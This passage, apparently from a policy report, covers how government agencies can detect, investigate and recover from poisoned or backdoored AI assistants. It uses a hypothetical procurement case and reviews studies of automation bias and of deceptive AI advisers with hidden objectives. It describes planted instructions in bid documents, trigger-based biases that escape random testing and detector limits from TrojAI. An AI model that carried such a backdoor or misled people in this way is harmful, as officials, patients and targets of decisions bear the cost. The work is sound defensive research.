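where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With these values,

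n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

An agency that runs 40 tenders a year would need 31 years to collect 1,250 real cases, so it has to build test cases from old tenders. Each test case should use a different tender, because 1,250 answers about one tender reveal little about the others.

The formula treats the two groups as unrelated. If every tender appears in both, the agency can look only at those where changing the names changed whether D's bid won. For example, if D wins only with the real names in 8% of tenders and only with the changed names in 3%, about 340 tenders, each run both ways, are enough.

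Testing many combinations produces false alarms. With four suppliers and 50 kinds of tender, the agency would make 200 comparisons, and at the 5% significance level about ten would look suspicious by chance. Repeating the suspicious comparisons on new tenders would rule out most of the false alarms.

A real difference shows that the name affects the recommendation, but not why. The assistant may have learned from honest reporting that D's radios last longer, which is a legitimate reason to prefer them unless the tender rules exclude it. Changing names also won't reveal influences that stay with the bid. If D's brochure contains a planted instruction, that bid will win under any name. To test for this, staff can enter the facts from each bid into a standard form and see whether D still wins.

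### Preferences that rarely appear

A 5-point rise across all tenders is an easy target compared with a preference that depends on a trigger. If a bias affects a fraction *p* of queries, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* random queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a bias that appears in one query in 10,000, a 95% chance requires

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

Encountering the bias is much easier than recognising it. An honest assistant would put D first in about 7,500 of those 30,000 rankings, so the tampered ranking would look like the others. The bias is also hard to detect in the totals. If it makes D win every time it appears, D's overall share rises from 25% to 25.0075%, and by the sample-size formula, detecting that increase takes more than 500 million cases per group.

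Random testing works better for behaviour that is obviously wrong, such as a command that downloads an unknown program. For a ranking, the agency does better to guess which condition triggers the bias. If the trigger is an arctic tender, every arctic test case may show the bias, and a few hundred could be enough to detect it. Testers can start with the contracts that D would most like to win. Audits of the weights may suggest other conditions to test.

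### Scored cases, logs and second opinions

An agency can also keep a set of tenders on which experts have already agreed a winner, and run the assistant on them every week and after every update. A sudden fall in the score is a good reason to investigate. The agency has to keep the cases secret, since a vendor that knew them could make sure the assistant passed. The set also needs near ties, because an assistant that favours D only when two bids are close would still pick the clear winners. Near ties have no right answer, so the testers check whether the assistant consistently favours one vendor.

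Logs let investigators connect a change in the rankings with a change in the system. For each recommendation, the agency should record the question, the retrieved documents, any saved memories, the system instructions and the model version, along with hashes of any of these files it holds. If the assistant began recommending option D more often in March, the log may show that a new document feed started that month. Staff should store the log where the assistant's administrators cannot edit it, because one of them could be the attacker.

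A second model can serve as a check if it does not fail in the same cases as the first. Suppose two assistants are each wrong on one tender in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on one tender in 100. But if both search the web and find the same false article about B, they will give the same wrong answer, and their agreement will make the article look more credible.

Two models can also share a weakness from training. Their developers may have used the same web crawl, one model may have been trained on text the other generated, or two products with different names may run on the same base model. The agency can ask vendors about this and give the second model documents from a separate source. When D's own brochure contains the planted text, both models must read it, so using models from different developers gives less protection.

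Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because untampered models often differ on close calls. The agency should measure how often they normally disagree and investigate changes in that rate. If the second model recommends A in half of the tenders where the first recommends D, but the two agree on all other tenders, the agency should examine the recommendations for D more closely.

### How often people accept wrong advice

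Many plans for military AI rely on a person to reject bad recommendations. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) tested how advice affects people's decisions in a national security setting. The 9,000 participants, adults from nine countries, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then saw advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI,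 peaked at 25% among those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% among those with the most. These figures include changes to both right and wrong answers, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how much harm it did.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only rounds where participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjustment for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 8.3% of the rounds where they received it, compared with 18.2% for the public. The paper's headline figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because their denominator also includes rounds with correct advice.

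Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and the surveys took place three years apart. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. This result is less reassuring for the supplier case, because an approved assistant comes with the same assurance of testing and keeps it after somebody tampers with it.

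Physicians did worse in a trial with a real language model. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives the registered plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

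Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores average three cases with sound advice and three with bad advice, so the loss on the bad ones was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger still. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it measures the harm from errors but can't show whether physicians would have done better alone.

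Experience only partly protects people from following wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

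These tasks had right answers that a careful person could often find. A choice of supplier is harder to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to verify. It also finds that explaining a recommendation doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a biased answer did no better after reading the model's reasoning, though the estimates are very imprecise.

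A more specific warning may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the physician trial with 72 participants and ChatGPT-5.1. Half saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't separate their effects. The researchers had also inserted the errors themselves, and there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share them. If the errors had come from a false article on the web, all three models might have given them a green light.

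Another precaution is to have the officer rank the bids before seeing the assistant's ranking. All the participants in the two aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, so those studies can't show whether this order reduces mistakes. But it does give the agency a useful record of how officers change their rankings after reading the advice. If most of the changes favour D, the agency has separated the assistant's effect from the merits of the bids. The record is less useful if the officer had already read the same false article about B.

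### Errors that an adversary chooses

An honest assistant makes some of its mistakes in easy cases, where somebody notices, and many of its mistakes don't help D. An attacker can interfere only where the stakes are high and the answer is hard to check. Average accuracy is therefore misleading. An assistant that gives bad advice only on the largest of 100 tenders is 99% accurate, which is higher than the 90% of an honest assistant that errs on ten.

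Good advice in other cases may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The physicians received bad advice in half of the relevant cases and the radiologists in 30%, far more often than an attacker needs to give it. A single bad recommendation after months of good ones could be harder to catch, though neither experiment tested this.

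*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI adviser that chose when to be wrong. Twenty-five teams of three students played 25 rounds of a trivia game. In each round, the teams discussed their answers and the AI's, divided points among the answers they trusted, and then learned which was right. The AI was right 75% of the time for ten rounds. In the remaining 15, it tried to lower the team's score, using one of two models of how people's trust changes.

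Both versions harmed the teams, and the version with a model trained on data posed a greater risk than the one based on psychological theory. No team had an adviser that made the same number of mistakes at random, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from choosing the mistakes. The students also gave the AI fewer points as they saw it fail, whereas a procurement officer isn't shown after each tender whether the advice was wrong.

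People may not notice even when an adviser works against them throughout. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% of people would normally choose the worse option (odds of 1 to 4), a fivefold increase in the odds would raise that share to 56%, and an eightfold increase would raise it to 67%.

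*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo and Kazemitabaar, 2025) found a similar result without an attacker. Novices worked on complex problems with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. They performed better with the chatbot that corrected them but rated both as equally helpful, and 71% didn't notice the flattery. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to monitor an assistant for tampering.

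*Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether an adviser in a trivia game is malicious or merely fallible. The prompt directs the model's attention to rounds in which the human players disagree, since a malicious adviser can side with the players who are wrong. An agency could similarly check its own records for tenders on which the committee was split. If the assistant supported D's side in nearly all of them and had no clear lean in the other tenders, ordinary error would be a less likely explanation.

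### From one recommendation to a decision

Several people can handle a recommendation before anyone acts on it, and each may assume that an earlier one checked it. In a hypothetical intelligence case, somebody publishes an article falsely claiming that a hostile state controls B. An analyst's assistant retrieves it and writes that reporting indicates foreign control. The analyst puts this into an assessment, which a second office cites. When the procurement assistant searches for information about B, it finds the article and both official documents, which look like three separate sources even though the claim in all of them comes from the article.

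A reviewer could stop this by tracing each claim to its source. Air University notes that the US intelligence community's analytic standards already call for such traceability, and asks how to verify that language models comply with them. In *CogSLLaM*, Mator, Johnson and colleagues (2026) at Leidos, an American defence contractor, propose software to help. It extracts the claims from a model's summary and from its sources, maps which claims support or contradict one another, and flags differences. In their example, a summary describes a widespread intrusion campaign against US energy infrastructure, but the sources mention unauthorised access at only two regional utilities.

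*CogSLLaM* is a proposal, and its planned tests with people have not yet been run. It would help against a summary that exaggerates its sources, but if the article about B is false and the summary repeats it accurately, the two will match. Somebody still has to ask who published the article and what evidence they had.

Military targeting leaves less time for such questions. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from a policy research institute, warns that a compromised system can influence decisions to use force even when a human remains formally in control. It says that Claude is reportedly part of one such system, the Maven Smart System. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American corps using Maven matched the targeting performance of a cell of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. A smaller team has fewer people who might notice a mistake. If 20 people shared the 1,000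 recommendations an hour that an official has claimed for Maven, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

Suppose a planted report leads a language model to describe a warehouse as a command post, which moves the warehouse up the list of targets. An image analyst reads the description, sees trucks outside the warehouse and agrees. The commander then receives two assessments that appear independent. The review would be stronger if the analyst described the building before reading the model's description, and if the commander required evidence from a source the model had not handled. A separate check against lists of hospitals, schools and other protected sites could prevent some of the worst mistakes, but only for buildings on those lists.

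The most direct evidence about a workflow comes from software security, where researchers have watched professionals use poisoned tools. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 developers on three programming tasks. Ten used a poisoned tool that wrote code from a description, ten used one that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The developers did not know about the poisoning. The table shows how many finished programs contained each flaw. An injection flaw lets an outsider slip commands into a program's input.

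| Flaw in the finished code | No AI tool | Poisoned completion tool | Poisoned generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 44% | 80% | 100% |
| Weak encryption mode | 11% | 30% | 80% |
| Database injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| System command injection | 20% | 50% | 70% |

The generation tool made three of the four flaws much more common. The exception was database injection, which nearly every developer without a tool also introduced. All four security specialists who used the generation tool accepted poisoned code at least once. The groups were small. None used an unpoisoned AI tool, so some of the increase may come from using any assistant that writes code.

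Oh and colleagues treated the developer as the final check, but a company can add others. A second programmer can review the code, and automated tools can search it for known flaws or test the running program with unusual inputs. Such tools are good at finding the flaws in the table. They would not catch a bad recommendation of a software library if the library had no known flaw yet.

Review is weakest when the harm is an omission. Mator and colleagues describe security teams using language models to summarise newly discovered vulnerabilities and recommend which to fix first. In a hypothetical attack, the assistant ranks a serious vulnerability near the bottom, the team runs out of time before reaching it, and nobody makes a visible mistake. To catch this, the team could examine a random sample of low-ranked items each week and compare the ranking with a public list of vulnerabilities that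 attackers already exploit. The aircraft experiments did not measure this kind of error, because participants always either received advice or had no chance to change their answer.

### When suspicion does the damage

Warning staff about tampering can make them reject good advice. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in 2003, when errors in the automated identification systems of Patriot missile batteries and a practice of defaulting to automatic settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

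How common such distrust is remains uncertain. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The paper says that it counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But its total of 516 rounds for the cadets is close to the number of easier rounds in which they should have received any AI advice:

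236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524

If the total includes advice that agreed with a correct first answer, people who kept that answer count as rejecting the advice. The true rate of algorithm aversion could then be much lower.

Warnings can change what people believe. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), 488 people took advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw explanations of the agent's manipulative tactics during the conversation shifted their beliefs towards the objective 78% less than those who didn't. They also judged the agent less reliable and less ethical, which was correct in this case. Every participant had a manipulative agent, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a warning system wrongly flags an honest one.

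Whether to keep using a suspect assistant depends on how likely the tampering is and how good the alternative is. Suppose staff choose the best supplier 75% of the time on their own, 85% of the time with an honest assistant and 45% of the time with a tampered one. If the probability of tampering is *q*, their expected success with the assistant is

0.85(1 − q) + 0.45q = 0.85 − 0.40q

This is better than 75% as long as *q* is below 25%. On these invented numbers, a vague rumour would not justify switching the assistant off. But the calculation gives every tender equal weight, and an attacker will care about some more than others. The agency should stop using the assistant for its largest contract at a much lower probability, but might keep using it to compare office chairs.

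An attacker may also want to create distrust. If an assistant that hasn't been tampered with ranks A first, supporters of D could claim it was compromised and push the committee back to the older procedure. Spreading such a rumour takes much less effort than planting a backdoor. The agency's best protection is test results and logs that it can examine quickly, so that staff don't have to choose between trusting the assistant completely and abandoning it.

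### Response and recovery

Suppose the name test shows a clear preference for D two weeks before the agency awards the contract. Before resetting the assistant, which could destroy evidence, staff should copy the logs, retrieved documents, saved memories, system instructions and model files. If a provider runs the model, they should record its exact version instead of copying the model files. The agency can then suspend the assistant for this tender and ask a team without access to its rankings to evaluate the bids again. If an insider may be responsible, people outside the group that runs the assistant should investigate.

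Investigators can locate the cause by replaying the tender many times, changing one component at a time. Each figure in the hypothetical results below comes from 200 runs.

| Change to the assistant | D ranked first |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Saved memories removed | 59% |
| Default system instructions restored | 62% |
| Web documents removed | 28% |
| Earlier version of the model | 60% |

The web documents are the likely source. Investigators could narrow the search by removing half of them at a time, which would isolate one document out of 64 in six rounds if only one is responsible. If several false articles support one another, removing any one may change little, so investigators have to test them in groups. The effect could also come from an honest article that happens to favour D, so a person has to read the identified documents and check their claims.

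If only switching to a different model removes the preference, the weights are the more likely source, and the audits of weights and training data become necessary. A customer of a remote service may be unable to do this replay if the provider has retired the version that gave the suspect advice. An agency that expects to investigate incidents should ask, when it signs the contract, for old versions to remain available.

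Finding the cause also gives a date from which the advice is doubtful. If the false article appeared on 3 March, the agency should list every recommendation since then that used it, including those in other offices, and trace which ones led to decisions. It should start with decisions it can still reverse, such as unsigned contracts, and those that could endanger people. Reports that repeated the article need corrections too, or another assistant may later retrieve them and reintroduce the false claim.

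If the model itself is poisoned, replacing it may take months. In the meantime, staff have to do the work without it, and they may be out of practice. *The AI Danger In the Making*, from the human factors research society HFES, warns that long reliance on AI can erode the skills people need to intervene. The agency could prevent some of this loss by having staff evaluate a few tenders each year without the assistant, which would also provide fresh cases for the scored set.

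Before the assistant returns to use, the agency should use new tenders to repeat the test that exposed the preference, then run the wider set of tests in case the repair caused another problem. If the sample is small, not finding the preference again is only weak evidence that it is gone. With 200 cases, the test would usually miss a remaining 5-point preference. Until it has collected enough cases, the agency could limit the assistant to routine purchases.

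Staff also need to know that a false article affected rankings of radio suppliers after 3 March, that tests found no effect on other purchases, and how many cases those tests included. A message saying only that the assistant was compromised would lead some of them to ignore the assistant for good and others to assume that the repair had solved everything. The agency should give the same details to the vendor and to other agencies that use the same document feed, whose assistants may have read the article too.

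## What this means for research and development priorities

The procurement agency can run name tests, keep logs and replay old tenders with existing tools. But it cannot check ten billion training documents, and nobody can say how likely a scanner is to find a backdoor that a hostile state planted. No single customer has much reason to fund research on those problems. Banerjee wants governments to do more about them, as do Aarne and Hershkovitz.

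### The case for more investment

The case for prioritizing this research rests on four claims: attacks can require few resources, an attacker can plant a backdoor long before using it, one compromised model reaches many users, and developers won't solve the problem without help.

Hershkovitz argues that attackers can often cause harm with few resources, while defenders need many to detect it, verify it and repair the damage. This is clearly true of attacks on text that a model retrieves. It is less certain for attacks on pretraining data, because nobody knows whether changing a finished commercial model takes hundreds of planted documents or tens of millions. But a state could afford an expensive attack. Banerjee and Aarne assume that the most capable governments can put 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion into a top-priority operation.

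The dormant poisoning that Hershkovitz warns of can work within one model, since an agent backdoor has survived three stages of later training. However, developers replace their models often, and a backdoor in the weights goes out of use with the old model unless the next one learns it too. Suppose planted text has an even chance of taking effect in each new generation, independently of the others. Over four generations, the chance that it works at least once is

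1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94

but the chance that it works in the particular model in use when the crisis begins is still 50%. Advance planting is a bigger danger on a classified network that keeps one approved version for years.

Banerjee and Aarne illustrate how far one compromised model could reach with a scenario in which Chinese intelligence poisons a leading coding agent in 2028. The agent adds subtle flaws only to software that looks American. Researchers discover this nine months later, and companies then have to treat everything updated in that time as compromised. Wide use also makes an attack easier to detect, because a backdoor that activates for millions of people gives millions of people a chance to notice it. An attacker who narrows the trigger to avoid this also reduces the harm. The number of users matters more for deciding who should pay for audits, since one good audit of a popular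 model protects every customer and each would rather somebody else paid for it.

Banerjee and Aarne accept that companies have reputational reasons to prevent tampering, but argue that security teams have limited resources and competing priorities, that protective measures slow researchers down, and that few companies know how to counter a foreign intelligence service. Companies still do some work to prevent tampering. Microsoft built one of the backdoor scanners, and *Trained to betray*, by its researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and saved models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

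A more convincing version of the argument is that an agency cannot easily tell a well-protected model from a poorly protected one, so it has little reason to pay more for protection. A developer that spends heavily on security therefore gains little over a rival that doesn't. Executives who installed a secret loyalty in a model also have no reason to fund a search for it.

Research on an attack can be worthwhile even if the attack is unlikely. If a programme costs *C* and a serious compromise would cost *L*, the programme pays for itself when it lowers the probability of a compromise by more than *C*/*L*. With invented figures of $50 million for the programme and $10 billion for the loss, the threshold is half a percentage point. Nobody knows how much a given programme would lower the probability, and the government might reduce the risk more by spending the same money elsewhere.

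### Objections

An attacker who wants bidder D chosen could bribe an official, break into the agency's network or put a false figure in D's bid. Any of these would be quicker than poisoning a model, but poisoning can reach places these methods can't. A poisoned model keeps its backdoor when it is installed on a classified network, where an outsider can't edit the documents. Poisoning also becomes more attractive as defenders block the easier methods. An agency running a single tender should still protect its document store and verify the bids before it spends anything on backdoor research. The case for that research is stronger for a government whose departments all rely on the same few models.

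Another objection is that there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state planting a backdoor in a deployed leading model. The claim about DeepSeek R1 concerns a lone researcher, and recent news has been about demonstrations. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reported that Microsoft researchers had backdoored an AI agent by modifying a few neurons, the small units that make up the model.

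The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence of safety, because current methods could easily miss one. Suppose there was a 10% chance that some leading model contained a state's backdoor, and that the searches so far would have found one in ten such backdoors. After those searches find nothing, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 0.091

or 9.1%, barely lower than before. But a fruitless search can never push the estimate above 10%. This reasoning supports paying for better searches, and gives no support to treating every model as compromised.

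Banerjee and Aarne accept that a constant bias is fairly easy to find, and say that the government mainly lacks staff, evaluation tools and procurement rules. They add that removing a bias is harder than finding it, because later training can suppress its open signs and leave subtler ones. People also disagree about what a politically neutral answer looks like. This is less of a problem in the supplier case, where swapping the names on the bids gives a clear standard. The agency therefore needs people to run the tests more than it needs new research on constant bias.

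The objection that laboratory backdoors are poor stand-ins for real ones is more troubling, because it casts doubt on both the reported attacks and the reported defences. Testers can partly answer it by hiding their backdoored models from the people who build the detectors, as one US programme did for several years.

### Results and lessons of TrojAI

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019. IARPA said it wanted software that could detect a backdoor quickly and accurately before anyone used the model. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the programme to cover more kinds of AI and the removal of backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the results.

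Research teams submitted their detectors to government testers, who ran them on models the teams had never seen and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The two best methods were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models when the detector has examples of clean and poisoned models to learn from, but it gets worse as models grow. Trigger inversion starts with a bad behaviour and works backwards to an input that causes it. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

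The detectors often learned quirks specific to one test round. In one round for language models, the testers included only models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams distinguished these models from clean ones perfectly. When the testers ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell roughly to chance. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors made little difference, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05.

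Twelve models are too few to be conclusive, but the result is relevant to the supplier case because someone who wants D to win a few more close contracts doesn't need a backdoor that works 95% of the time.

The programme's tests of linear probes support the same conclusion. Reese and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of 40 backdoored models. When the attacker's response always came straight after the trigger during training, the best probe for each backdoor averaged an AUROC of 0.998. When the response could come anywhere later in the text, the average fell to 0.865. A ranking that favours D is more like the second case, because the bias can affect any part of a long answer.

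Clean models also caused false alarms. Some had learned misleading shortcuts from untampered data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans". The pattern that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek's code may be an example in a language model.

Removing a backdoor without harming the model remains an unsolved problem. The teams could make backdoors less effective, but could not guarantee that any model was free of them afterwards. The programme also left gaps in some of the areas that matter most for current assistants. It did little work on models with more than seven billion parameters, AI agents or backdoors planted during RLHF, and it excluded the filtering of training data.

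TrojAI's results give funders a reason to support several groups with different methods, which may be the programme's most useful lesson for them. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, although the advantage was less consistent on models that the testers had held back. Reese and colleagues write that other programmes at IARPA and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, intend to continue the work, but they do not name the programmes.

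### Proposals for new programmes

Banerjee and Aarne's first recommendation is for government-led exercises in which experts attack AI developers with their permission. Their model is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The weaknesses it exposed helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command.

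In the new exercises, intelligence agency teams would try to break into a developer's systems, and private security firms would try to poison models on separate test systems, since spoiling a real training run could waste millions of dollars. One or two developers would volunteer at first, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The results would be classified, but the developers would share anonymised lessons.

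Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test pretraining poisoning this way, because the poison has to survive the whole development process. This gap is serious because they consider pretraining one of the two main routes of attack. An exercise could train small models from start to finish, but as with the published experiments, the results might not hold for larger models.

They also want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary security standards that protect integrity as well as secrecy. The standards would have three levels, each defined by the attacker it should withstand.

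| Level | Attackers | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Standard operations by many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100, for about a year | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, over several years | Nearly $1 billion |

These levels make clear which attacks a developer claims to withstand. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning covers poisoning and backdoors but does not set levels of protection. However, an attacker's budget is a poor measure of the threat from some insiders. A chief executive who can override security controls may need no money, so the standards would also have to limit what any one person can approve.

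The third proposal is a centre where developers, data centre operators and security agencies would exchange warnings. Agencies would supply intelligence about attackers, and companies would report incidents and new methods. Developers might hesitate to discuss poisoning with competitors because antitrust law may not protect such exchanges, so Banerjee and Aarne want an explicit legal exemption.

Finally, they propose three research programmes, each with its own manager, at agencies such as DARPA, IARPA or Britain's ARIA. The first would develop ways to detect poisoned data and hidden loyalties, with one team planting them and another searching for them. The second would secure the computers used for training. The third would look for ways to get useful work from a model that may be compromised, by monitoring it and limiting what it can do. To attract specialists, they suggest part-time posts,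 an office near San Francisco, and placements of 6 to 12 months for company researchers. They do not publish a budget.

Hershkovitz, whose study had support from Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry, names six research gaps:

- detecting poison in text collections as large as the internet;
- tracing tampering in a model to its source;
- repairing a model without retraining all of it;
- assuring the supply chain for data and models;
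- building simulations and war games;
- managing analysts' confidence when a model may be unreliable.

The first four overlap heavily with Banerjee and Aarne's programmes. The other two concern the people who use the advice, whom Banerjee and Aarne discuss much less. Hershkovitz would use war games to study how analysts and decision-makers behave when a model's answers are plausible but wrong. He also points out that people and models increasingly learn from the same public sources, such as Wikipedia, so a reviewer may share the assistant's error no matter how secure the developer is.

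Hershkovitz's proposals fit the supplier case better because they also cover false documents and misplaced trust. Banerjee and Aarne say more about who should do the work and in what order, and their proposals are stronger against a state that attacks a developer directly. A government could combine the two sets of proposals by including users in the exercises. The attackers would alter a test model, procurement staff would use it on old tenders, and the organisers would count how many bad recommendations reached a final decision.

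### Government measures and the White House accord

Parts of this already exist in some form. The White House's July 2025 AI plan contains 103 recommendations, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). One was to create an information-sharing centre, but Banerjee and Aarne object that it would serve critical industries that use AI and leave out the companies that develop the leading models.

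President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). A national security memorandum followed on 6 June. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the two as a turn towards caution, although faster AI adoption is also a stated goal of both.

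The order gives the government 30 days to review powerful models before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. It also sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, which could serve some of the functions of the proposed information-sharing centre. The clearinghouse would help against poisoning only if developers reported poisoned data as well as ordinary software flaws.

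Thirty days is enough time to test for a constant bias but may be too short to search for an unknown trigger, particularly if reviewers have no access to the weights. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the voluntary framework behind the reviews. While the framework remains secret, a customer cannot know whether a reviewed model was tested for tampering.

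Later that month, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers as technical controls within the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

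The auditors might not look for tampering. The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* cover unintended hacking by a model, and the model's capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats. They do not mention poisoned data, backdoors or hidden loyalties. The auditor assesses whether the company's own controls are "operating as intended", so a company without controls against poisoning could pass. An auditor could interpret alignment to include hidden loyalties, but the quoted text does not require this.

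The accord also lacks a common auditor and a single testing method, according to Business Standard. The companies say they will meet regularly to set standards. Two auditors have called for more. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the independent assessments, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors have a commercial interest in the subject, but their concern is reasonable because, without a shared standard, a company can choose an auditor who never examines the training data.

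The board committee could be more valuable against tampering than it first appears, because the auditors report to it, which gives it some chance of learning that an executive has interfered with a model. For that to work, the people who keep the training records would need to be able to report to the committee without going through the executive.

ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites a 2025 information sheet on training data from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies, which treats data as a critical part of the AI supply chain. An agency can act on this without a new law by writing requirements for data records and integrity audits into its contracts.

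### Comparing the lines of research

The table compares six lines of work. The last column proposes tests that could show whether each had succeeded.

| Line of work | Route it addresses | Evidence of progress | Who could pay | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Poisoned datasets, altered or replaced models | Hashes and signatures protect finished files; recording a whole training run is still difficult | Developers, through contract requirements | Investigators find when and where a test team inserted one altered batch of data |
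| Data filtering | Poison in pretraining and fine-tuning | Filters remove crude poison but miss many plausible false claims | Developers, with public research grants | A filter stops new poison written by people who know how it works, and keeps nearly all clean text |
| White-box detection | Backdoors and loyalties in the weights | Scanners find many fixed triggers; no method finds every backdoor | IARPA, DARPA and similar agencies | Auditors identify subtly biased models in a blind test that includes clean ones |
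| Removal of unknown backdoors | Backdoors and loyalties in the weights | Promising results on related backdoors; no guarantee of removal | Research agencies and developers | A separate team that knows the trigger can no longer activate the backdoor, and the model works as well as before |
| Inference verification | A provider that serves a different model or selects among answers | Tests detect some replaced models; small or rare changes escape them | Cloud providers and large customers | A customer detects a small planted change without receiving many false alarms |
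| Human review | Every route, including false documents | Experiments have measured the harm from bad advice, but have tested few remedies | Agencies that rely on the advice | Reviewers reject more planted errors without rejecting more good advice |

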